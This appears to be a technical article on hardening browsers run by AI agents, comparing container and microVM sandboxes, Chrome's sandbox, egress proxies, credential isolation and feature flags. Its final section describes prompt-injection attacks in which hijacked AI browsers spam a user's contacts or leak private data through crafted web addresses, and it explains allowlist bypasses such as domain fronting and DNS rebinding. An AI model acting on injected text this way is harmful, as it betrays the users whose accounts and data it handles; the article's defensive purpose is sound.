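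| Product | Boundary | Risky kernel features reachable, of 14 | Host details exposed, of 28 checks | Isolation software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor | gVisor | 5 | 2 | Current |
| E2B, self-hosted | Firecracker microVM | 7 | 0 | Same version for 399 days |
| microsandbox | libkrun microVM | 11 | 0 | Current |
| Daytona, open-source version | runc container | 11 | 10 | Current |
| Arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor microVM | 12 | 1 | Same version for 471 days |

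The kernel column makes the microVMs look worse than they are. In a microVM, a risky feature normally belongs to the guest's kernel, so an attacker who exploits it takes over the guest and still has to get past the monitor. In Daytona's container, the same feature belongs to the host's kernel. Programs inside Arrakis's guest, however, could use the interface for creating further virtual machines, which gives an attacker more of the virtualisation code to attack.

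Daytona had the most serious default. Its code starts every container in privileged mode, and an operator can't switch this off without editing the program. This setting disables Docker's seccomp and AppArmor protections, and it rules out user namespaces and the option that stops setuid programs from granting extra privileges. The sandbox also exposed the serial numbers of the host's disks. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found these missing protections but didn't try to break out. Running Chrome as an unprivileged user would matter more in this version of Daytona than in an ordinary container, because root has much more power there.

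Daytona did well on updates because its standard installation takes runc from Docker, which had fixed the November flaws. Some products with stronger boundaries were far behind. Arrakis had missed 12 releases of Cloud Hypervisor, including one that fixed a virtual disk flaw that could lead to a full escape, according to its advisory. Self-hosted E2B lacked the fix for a memory bug in one of Firecracker's virtual devices, published on 7 April. The version used by E2B's cloud service isn't public. So E2B could be right that Copy Fail didn't threaten its hosts, even though its self-hosted product had an unfixed bug in the boundary itself.

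Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted the vulnerabilities published in the two years to May 2026. Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor had two each, and the researchers classed three of those four as possible or actual ways to reach the host. runc had four, all escapes of some kind; gVisor had three, none of them an escape to the host; and the Linux kernel had about 3,500. These counts depend on how hard people look for vulnerabilities. libkrun, the software behind microsandbox, had none, but the researchers found no public bug-hunting programme for it and treat its safety as unmeasured.

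gVisor came out best on escape resistance, and it was the only one of the five products with continuous public bug-hunting. Its developers often ship a fix long before they announce the vulnerability. For four recent bugs, the gap was between 165 and 458 days. An operator who installs each release gets these fixes early, but one who waits for security notices could run a flawed version for more than a year. Andronchik and Lokhmakov refuse to combine their results into an overall ranking, and a company choosing a product would have to check the versions again, since these are measurements from May.

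### What agent developers use now

Anthropic's deployment guide lists containers, gVisor and virtual machines as options, and recommends the stronger ones for code from many customers or for untrusted content. Its sample command for a hardened container is stricter than the one in the repaired deployment. It makes the container's files read-only, keeps temporary files in memory and limits the container to 2 GB of memory, two processors and 100 processes. It also blocks network access except for a connection to a proxy.

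An operator would have to adapt that command for Chrome. It removes the `SYS_CHROOT` capability, which the repaired deployment had to put back. The process limit of 100 is probably too low, because Linux counts threads towards it and Chrome runs many. Read-only files and temporary storage in memory suit Chrome, which needs to write only to its profile, cache and a few temporary folders.

An operator can't tell from the word "sandbox" in a product's name which boundary it uses. The Playwright example from Agent Sandbox, the Kubernetes project, doesn't request gVisor or Kata, so on a cluster with ordinary defaults the browser would share the machine's kernel. The example's unprivileged account gives some protection but wouldn't have stopped Copy Fail. If the cluster has a stronger boundary installed, a separate Kubernetes setting can select it.

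Docker Sandboxes is Docker's product for running agents. According to *Sandbox Kit*, a list of Docker's announcements, the company published a format in September 2026 for packaging an agent's network rules, credentials and storage together. It introduced a cloud version in October, and a November kit gives coding agents web access with network controls. These are Docker's own summaries and include no tests of how well the isolation works, but a fixed package would at least make it harder for one forgotten launch option to weaken a deployment.

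Browser Use has moved its hosted agents from containers and other platforms to microVMs, according to *How Browser Use Built Their Agent Sandbox Infrastructure on Bare Metal* by Unikraft, its supplier. Browser Use had tried Docker and Kubernetes and found that containers didn't isolate untrusted code strongly enough. Daytona performed well but cost too much at scale. Each agent now runs in its own microVM, which Unikraft says costs about $0.30 an hour per browser.

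The microVM receives only a session token, a session ID and the address of a control service. That service holds the real credentials, calls the language model and uploads files for the agent. Unikraft concludes that the agent has "nothing worth stealing and nothing worth preserving". The claim is fair for cloud keys and database passwords, but an attacker in the microVM could still use the session token to make any request the control service allows for that session.

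### The case for relying on the outer boundary

A developer who runs the browser inside a disposable virtual machine may reasonably ask why it needs a sandbox as well. Perot and Chen run Chrome as root with its sandbox off, inside gVisor. They write that root is "not a security risk" here, because root inside gVisor does not have root's power over the host.

The outer boundary also contains attacks that Chrome's sandbox can't, such as malicious software that a developer installs by mistake, or commands that an agent runs because of injected text. It works even when an attacker has a sandbox escape, and there were many of those in 2026. If an agent runs shell commands in a default container and the operator has time for only one improvement, the operator should probably choose a microVM.

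However, an outer boundary protects only what is outside it. In Perot and Chen's first example, Chrome shares a container with the OpenClaw agent. That container can write to two folders on the host, one of which holds the agent's settings, including the password for its chat account. With the browser sandbox off, a page that took over Chrome could read the password and alter the settings, and the changes would survive a restart. This could happen even with gVisor working as intended. Perot and Chen warn readers not to use the post's simplified settings in real deployments, and their most elaborate agent has a separate container for the browser.

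Turning the sandbox off also makes the outer boundary easier to attack. Without Chrome's system call filter, code in a renderer can try every system call that the Sentry or the guest's kernel offers. If it runs as root in a virtual machine, it may also be able to access the virtual devices directly. If an operator runs an outdated Firecracker, the browser sandbox could keep an attacker from reaching a known flaw in it.

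How much this matters depends on what the browser holds and how long it lives.

### A single-use browser

If the research agent opens each page in a new microVM, returns the text and then deletes the machine, the browser is not logged in to any accounts, and the API key and project folder are kept outside the microVM, a malicious page that takes over the browser gains almost nothing inside it. The only content there is the attacker's own page, and the attacker already controls the text the model receives from it. Chrome's sandbox would protect little except the microVM boundary and the network around it.

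Most agents don't work this way. A browser that lasts for one question may open 40 pages, and if the third is malicious, its author can change what the agent sees on the remaining 37. The agent might then attribute the attacker's text to a trusted newspaper, and the model couldn't tell. Deleting the machine afterwards wouldn't correct the agent's answer. With the sandbox and site isolation on, the malicious page would be confined to a renderer for its own site, and the attacker would need to escape it to change the other pages.

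Starting a separate machine for every page would avoid the problem without the browser sandbox. At Unikraft's price, running 40 machines for 20 seconds each would cost about seven cents, if the hourly rate applies to such short periods. But many ordinary tasks would be difficult, because the agent would have to follow links, fill in forms and get past cookie notices across machines that share no state.

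Operators should also check whether a "disposable" machine is destroyed after use. Browser Use's microVMs pause when idle and resume for the next request, according to Unikraft. This saves money, but a compromised machine would resume with the attacker's code still in its memory. To remove that code, the operator has to destroy the machine and start from a clean image.

### A long-lived browser

Suppose the company lets its agent handle customers' support tickets. The agent's browser runs inside the virtual machine and stays logged in to an email account, a ticket system and a payment service for weeks. With `--no-sandbox`, a malicious page linked from a ticket could read the cookies for all three services and use the accounts. It could then stay in the browser, watch the agent's work and falsify its results. The company would lose its customers' data even though the host remained safe.

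In this case, the browser sandbox keeps the malicious page's renderer away from the profile folder and the other sites' processes, so the attacker needs a sandbox escape before reaching the email account. The virtual machine can't provide this protection because the three sessions and the malicious page all run inside the same guest.

The operator can reproduce part of this separation with several machines, for example one for each customer account and another for unknown links. This limits the loss even if an attacker escapes Chrome's sandbox. However, each additional browser needs its own memory and logins, and a site the agent is logged in to can still show content from strangers.

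Running Chrome's sandbox inside a virtual machine has few drawbacks compared with running the virtual machine alone. The strongest argument against letting Chrome create user namespaces was that they expose more of the host's kernel. In a virtual machine, they expose more of the guest's kernel instead, so the operator can allow them. Under gVisor, the operator should check that Chrome's sandbox actually starts, since the Sentry has to imitate every kernel feature the sandbox uses.

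The small company in the example could reasonably keep the agent in one container and run the browser in another under gVisor or in a microVM, with Chrome's sandbox on and a new browser for each question. If its server supports neither gVisor nor microVMs, the hardened container with prompt kernel updates is still much better than the original setup. Leaving the sandbox off is defensible only for a browser that holds no logins, opens one untrusted page and is then discarded. Even that browser needs some network access to load the page.

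## Limiting what a compromised browser can reach

An attacker who takes over an agent's browser can use its internet connection, whether the browser runs in a container or a microVM. The attacker can also look for other machines on the company's network, use any logins stored in the browser and change the text that the agent receives. The operator can limit this damage with controls outside the browser and make a takeover less likely by reducing the number of bugs attackers can exploit.

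### Internal addresses and the metadata service

On a rented cloud server, the most valuable address for an attacker is often 169.254.169.254. In Amazon's cloud, AWS, this is the metadata service, which provides temporary credentials for the machine's role, a set of permissions in the customer's cloud account. These credentials save customers from copying long-lived keys onto their servers.

Latacora's *ECS on EC2* (2025) describes an attack on ECS, Amazon's service for running containers. By default, a container can get the machine's credentials from the metadata service. An attacker can use these to impersonate the program that manages the machine's containers, and Amazon's systems will then send the attacker the credentials for every task on that machine. A compromised browser container with no credentials of its own could therefore expose those of a payment service on the same machine.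 AWS leaves it to customers to block this route.

If nothing on the machine needs the metadata service, the operator can turn it off in AWS's settings. Otherwise, the operator can lower the hop limit, the number of network steps the service's reply may take. With a limit of 1, the reply reaches programs running directly on the machine but not those in an ordinary container, because entering the container takes another step. According to AWS's *IMDSv2*, Amazon Linux 2023 sets the limit to 2 so that containers can use the service. AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* warns that a limit of 1 can cause problems in containers, but here the purpose is to keep the browser's container from reaching the service. A limit of 1 doesn't block a container that shares the host's network.

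On newer cloud machines, the metadata service also requires a token, which a program has to get with a different kind of HTTP request from the one a browser sends to open a link. This stops attackers who can only make a server open a link, but not those running their own code in an unsandboxed renderer. The service can have an IPv6 address as well as an IPv4 one, so firewall rules have to cover both.

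Li and Wang recommend putting browser containers in a separate network zone that can reach the internet but nothing internal. On the example company's single server, Docker can do this with a network that has no route out. A proxy, a program that forwards requests for others, joins both that network and an ordinary one:

```bash
docker network create --internal browser-net
docker network create outside
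docker run -d --name proxy --network browser-net filter-proxy
docker network connect outside proxy
```

Here `filter-proxy` stands for whichever proxy image the operator chooses. The operator starts the browser's container with `--network browser-net` and gives Playwright the proxy's address when it launches Chromium. Anthropic warns that some programs ignore proxy settings, and an attacker's code can too, so the internal network is also needed to block direct connections to the internet.

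The proxy can reach both sides, so it has to block internal destinations itself. For each request, it should look up the site's IP address, reject it if it is in a private range or is the metadata address, and otherwise connect to that same address. A second lookup would allow DNS rebinding, in which an attacker who controls the domain returns a harmless address for the check and an internal one for the connection. Redirects reach the proxy as new requests, so they go through the same check.

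Li and Wang advise testing the result by trying to reach the metadata service, databases and other internal systems from inside the browser's container. The test should also include the agent's container and any services on the host, because containers on an internal Docker network can still reach each other and sometimes the host.

### Why lists of approved sites leak

The research agent reads sites that nobody chose in advance, so its proxy can block internal addresses but not the attacker's own server. If an agent needs only a few sites, its proxy can use an allowlist and reject everything else. This is much stricter, but attackers can still get around it with the redirects that Li and Wang used or by other means.

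Allowlist entries can be too broad. PromptArmor gives the example of a company that needs one service hosted on Microsoft's cloud and approves `*.azure.com`. An attacker can rent a virtual machine there, give it a name that matches the pattern and host a malicious site on it. Approving a hosting service that accepts uploads from anyone creates a similar problem. An attacker can store an exploit there for the browser to load, and the compromised browser can then use the same service to communicate with the attacker.

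Encryption also hides part of each request from a proxy. By default, the proxy can read only the site name that the program gives when it opens an HTTPS connection. In domain fronting, the program gives an approved name but requests a different site inside the encrypted part, which can work if one provider hosts both. To prevent this, Anthropic suggests a proxy that decrypts, checks and re-encrypts the traffic. The browser then has to trust the proxy's certificate, and the proxy needs careful protection because it handles every password and cookie in readable form.

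Even a perfectly enforced allowlist lets the browser send data to any site on it. If an approved site accepts public comments, an attacker can make the compromised browser post the data in one.

### Keeping keys outside the boundary

Running the browser and agent in separate containers keeps the API key away from the browser, but the agent's container still holds it. Anthropic recommends keeping keys in a proxy outside the agent's boundary. The agent sends model requests to the proxy without a key. The proxy checks that each request is for a permitted service, adds the key and forwards the request to the model provider. Anthropic's Claude Code has a setting for the address it sends these requests to, as do many other agent programs.

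Other services are harder to handle this way because the agent's connections to them are usually encrypted, so an ordinary proxy can't add a key. The operator can use a decrypting proxy or write a custom tool. For example, the agent could use a custom tool to request a file from a private code repository, and a service outside the container would log in, fetch the file and return it. This avoids decrypting traffic, but the operator has to write a tool for each service.

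An attacker who takes over the agent's container can still send requests through the proxy, run up a bill and read the answers. But they can't copy the key and keep using it after the operator shuts the container down. The proxy can also enforce a spending limit and log every request, which makes misuse easier to notice.

Login cookies are harder to protect because the browser normally stores them itself. The operator can give the agent its own account on each site, with access to as little as possible, such as one shared mailbox instead of an employee's whole account. Li and Wang also recommend keeping one user's cookies out of browsers that serve other users.

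### Single-use browsers and read-only files

Li and Wang prefer a new browser for each task, which the operator destroys when the task ends. A malicious page can then read or falsify only what belongs to that task. Single-use browsers also receive updates sooner, because a container that runs for weeks keeps its original Chromium even after the operator has built a newer image. If a new browser for each task is too slow, Li and Wang suggest at least separating different users and tasks with different security needs.

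The operator can also make the container's files read-only, as Anthropic's sample command does. For the repaired deployment, this takes three more options in the `docker run` command:

```bash
  --read-only \
  --tmpfs /tmp:rw,noexec,nosuid,size=500m \
  --tmpfs /home/agent:rw,noexec,nosuid,size=500m \
```

The two `--tmpfs` folders exist only in memory and disappear when the container stops. `noexec` prevents programs saved there from being run directly, and `nosuid` makes Linux ignore their setuid bits. An attacker can no longer replace Chromium or add a scheduled task. They can still run code in the memory of the process they took over, or run a script with Python if the image includes it. That code can keep running until its process ends, so a read-only container still needs to be short-lived. The project folder also stays writable if the operator mounts it in the same container.

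Even without an exploit, a page can cause trouble by running an endless loop or using up memory. Li and Wang recommend processor and memory limits for the container and a time limit for loading each page.

### Updating Chrome without breaking the agent

Chrome's developers fixed more than 1,600 vulnerabilities between 2020 and 2025, according to Google Project Zero figures quoted by Li and Wang. Teams have practical reasons to pin a version, but they don't have to keep it for months.

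An operator can pin exact versions in the Dockerfile and have an automated job update them. The job would rebuild the image, run the agent on a saved set of pages and deploy the new version if the results are good enough. If the test fails, someone has to decide whether to fix the problem immediately or run the old browser a little longer. Google's target for exploited bugs is seven days, so a weekly job could double the time an agent stays exposed. A daily job would be better, and the operator should be able to start it by hand when Google announces such a bug.

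An operator can use Playwright's `channel` option to launch an installed copy of Google Chrome, and update that copy as soon as Google publishes a fix instead of waiting for Playwright's next Chromium build. This makes compatibility problems between Playwright and the browser more likely.

Li and Wang's checklist starts with finding every server-side browser, including those in background services. They also note that Playwright, Puppeteer and Selenium need their own security updates. They call it a "dangerous misconception" to think that the latest version solves the problem, because zero-days can still affect it.

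### Turning off parts of Chrome

An operator can also disable features that the agent doesn't need. Li and Wang estimate that about 16% of Chrome's high-severity vulnerabilities from 2023 to 2025 involved the GPU or WebGL, which lets pages draw 3D graphics. Another 23% or so involved V8's just-in-time (JIT) compilation of JavaScript into machine code. They conclude that disabling both would remove nearly 40% of these vulnerabilities.

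The real reduction is probably smaller. `--disable-gpu` turns off hardware acceleration, but Chrome may still start a GPU process and draw in software. The percentages are also based on bugs rather than attacks, and in 2026 attackers exploited bugs in Chrome's CSS and XML code too, which these options don't disable.

Several of the seven flags that Li and Wang recommend don't seem to exist in current Chrome. Five are missing from peter.sh's *List of Chromium Command Line Switches*, updated in April 2026. That list is incomplete, since it also omits `--disable-extensions`, which *Chrome Flags for Tooling*, a guide to launch options for automated browsers, describes as working. But the flags for WebRTC, plugins and PDFs are also missing from another list, Paoding Software's *Chrome switches*. According to The Chromium Projects' *Run Chromium with command-line switches*, there is no list of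 all switches, and some may change or disappear without notice.

| Recommended flag | In peter.sh's list | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| `--disable-gpu` | Yes | Use it |
| `--disable-webgl` | Yes | Use it |
| `--disable-extensions` | No | Use it; *Chrome Flags for Tooling* lists it |
| `--disable-webrtc` | No | Block direct connections in the network |
| `--disable-plugins` | No | Don't rely on it |
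| `--disable-pdf-extension` | No | Don't rely on it |
| `--jitless` | No | Pass it to V8 as `--js-flags=--jitless` |

Chrome normally ignores a flag it doesn't recognise, so an operator who copies the whole list sees no error and may assume all these features are off. This could matter for WebRTC, which browsers use for calls and other direct connections, because WebRTC can reveal internal network addresses. The internal Docker network blocks direct connections to the outside, but a page can still reach bugs in the WebRTC code.

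`--jitless` is a V8 flag, so Chrome has to pass it on to V8. A user in the forum thread *V8 JIT JavaScript/Wasm engine can be disabled & configured* launched Chrome 122 on Linux this way and found that WebAssembly no longer worked. Some demanding web applications need WebAssembly, a compact code format, so an agent that uses those applications can't run Chrome with `--jitless`.

The flag also slows JavaScript. When the V8 team introduced it in 2019, Speedometer 2.0, a test meant to resemble typical web applications, ran about 40% slower. About half of the slowdown came from slower text-pattern matching, which the team expected to improve. A test of developer tools slowed by 80%, but a simulated session on a YouTube app for televisions slowed by only 6%. These figures are old, and Chrome's normal speed has kept rising, according to Google's *A Double Victory for Web Speed*, so the gap may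 have changed in either direction.

The slowdown from disabling JIT compilation would probably be acceptable for a research agent that mostly reads articles, but the operator should test it on the sites the agent visits. Microsoft's *Control use of JavaScript JIT* describes a similar setting for Edge that allows exceptions for particular sites. An operator could get much the same result with two browsers, one with JIT disabled for unknown pages and one with it enabled for a few trusted applications.

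### SEChrome

SEChrome, Li and Wang's open-source tool, is meant to limit the damage after an exploit succeeds. It starts Chrome under its own supervision and checks the browser's system calls against rules for opening files, starting programs and using the network. The file and program rules are allowlists, so SEChrome blocks any file or program not on them. It also records what it blocks, which could help an operator notice an attack.

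SEChrome's faster mode uses seccomp. The other uses ptrace, the Linux feature that debuggers use to pause a program and inspect it. Ptrace mode can examine each call in more detail and needs no special privileges, but constantly switching between Chrome and the supervising program takes time. Li and Wang measured both modes on Chrome 143:

| Benchmark | Slowdown with seccomp | Slowdown with ptrace |
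|---|---|---|
| Speedometer (web applications) | 0.69% | 33.10% |
| MotionMark (graphics) | 0.05% | 23.72% |
| JetStream (JavaScript and WebAssembly) | 1.82% | 11.31% |

Seccomp mode needs `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, which the repaired deployment deliberately leaves out.

Li and Wang report that exploits for five known vulnerabilities in old versions of Chrome all failed in their tests. In three cases, involving V8, WebAssembly and an image library, the attacker could run only harmless commands on the allowlist. The fourth exploit used an XML processing bug that let attackers read files, but they could read only harmless permitted files. The fifth failed because Li and Wang had started Chrome with an option that turned off the faulty V8 compiler, so it is evidence for disabling features, not for SEChrome's filter.

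SEChrome's developers ran these tests on their own tool, and the attacks were fairly simple. They tried to read files or start programs, which SEChrome blocks. An attacker who knew about SEChrome could stay inside the browser, read its cookies and falsify the page text that the agent receives, without needing a new program or an unusual file.

The browser sandbox already stops a compromised renderer from opening files or starting programs, so SEChrome adds less protection when the sandbox is on, though it could still help after a sandbox escape. It is most useful on a platform where the operator can't get the browser sandbox to start, and ptrace mode may be worth the slowdown there.

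### Prompt injection through a working browser

These measures do much less against text that causes the model to misuse a browser that works as intended. Zenity's demonstrations at Black Hat covered AI browsers from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity, according to the OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches*. In one case, a hijacked agent sent spam to a user's WhatsApp contacts. A proxy would treat such messages as ordinary traffic, because they go to an approved site from an account that is allowed to send them.

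Network and credential limits still help in some cases. If injected text makes the agent try to open an internal database page, the proxy blocks the request just as it would block one made by an exploit. The model can't reveal a key it never receives. But the leak that Trail of Bits demonstrated, with private data placed in a web address, would still work, because a research agent's proxy has to allow most public addresses.

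OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a defence against agents leaking data through the web addresses they open. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, OpenAI runs a separate crawler and lets ChatGPT open addresses the crawler has already found. It treats an address the model has just put together as unsafe, since it may contain a user's data. OpenAI then either shows the user what the address would transmit and asks for confirmation, or blocks it and tells the agent to try another way.

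Embrace The Red, a security researcher's blog, concludes that this makes attacks more complex but doesn't solve the problem. An attacker could, for example, publish many pages in advance and learn a little from which one the agent opens. The check also doesn't cover harmful actions on a site where the agent is logged in, so the support agent with access to customers' email could still send a damaging reply. Its operator could require a person to approve outgoing messages, or limit the agent to writing drafts.
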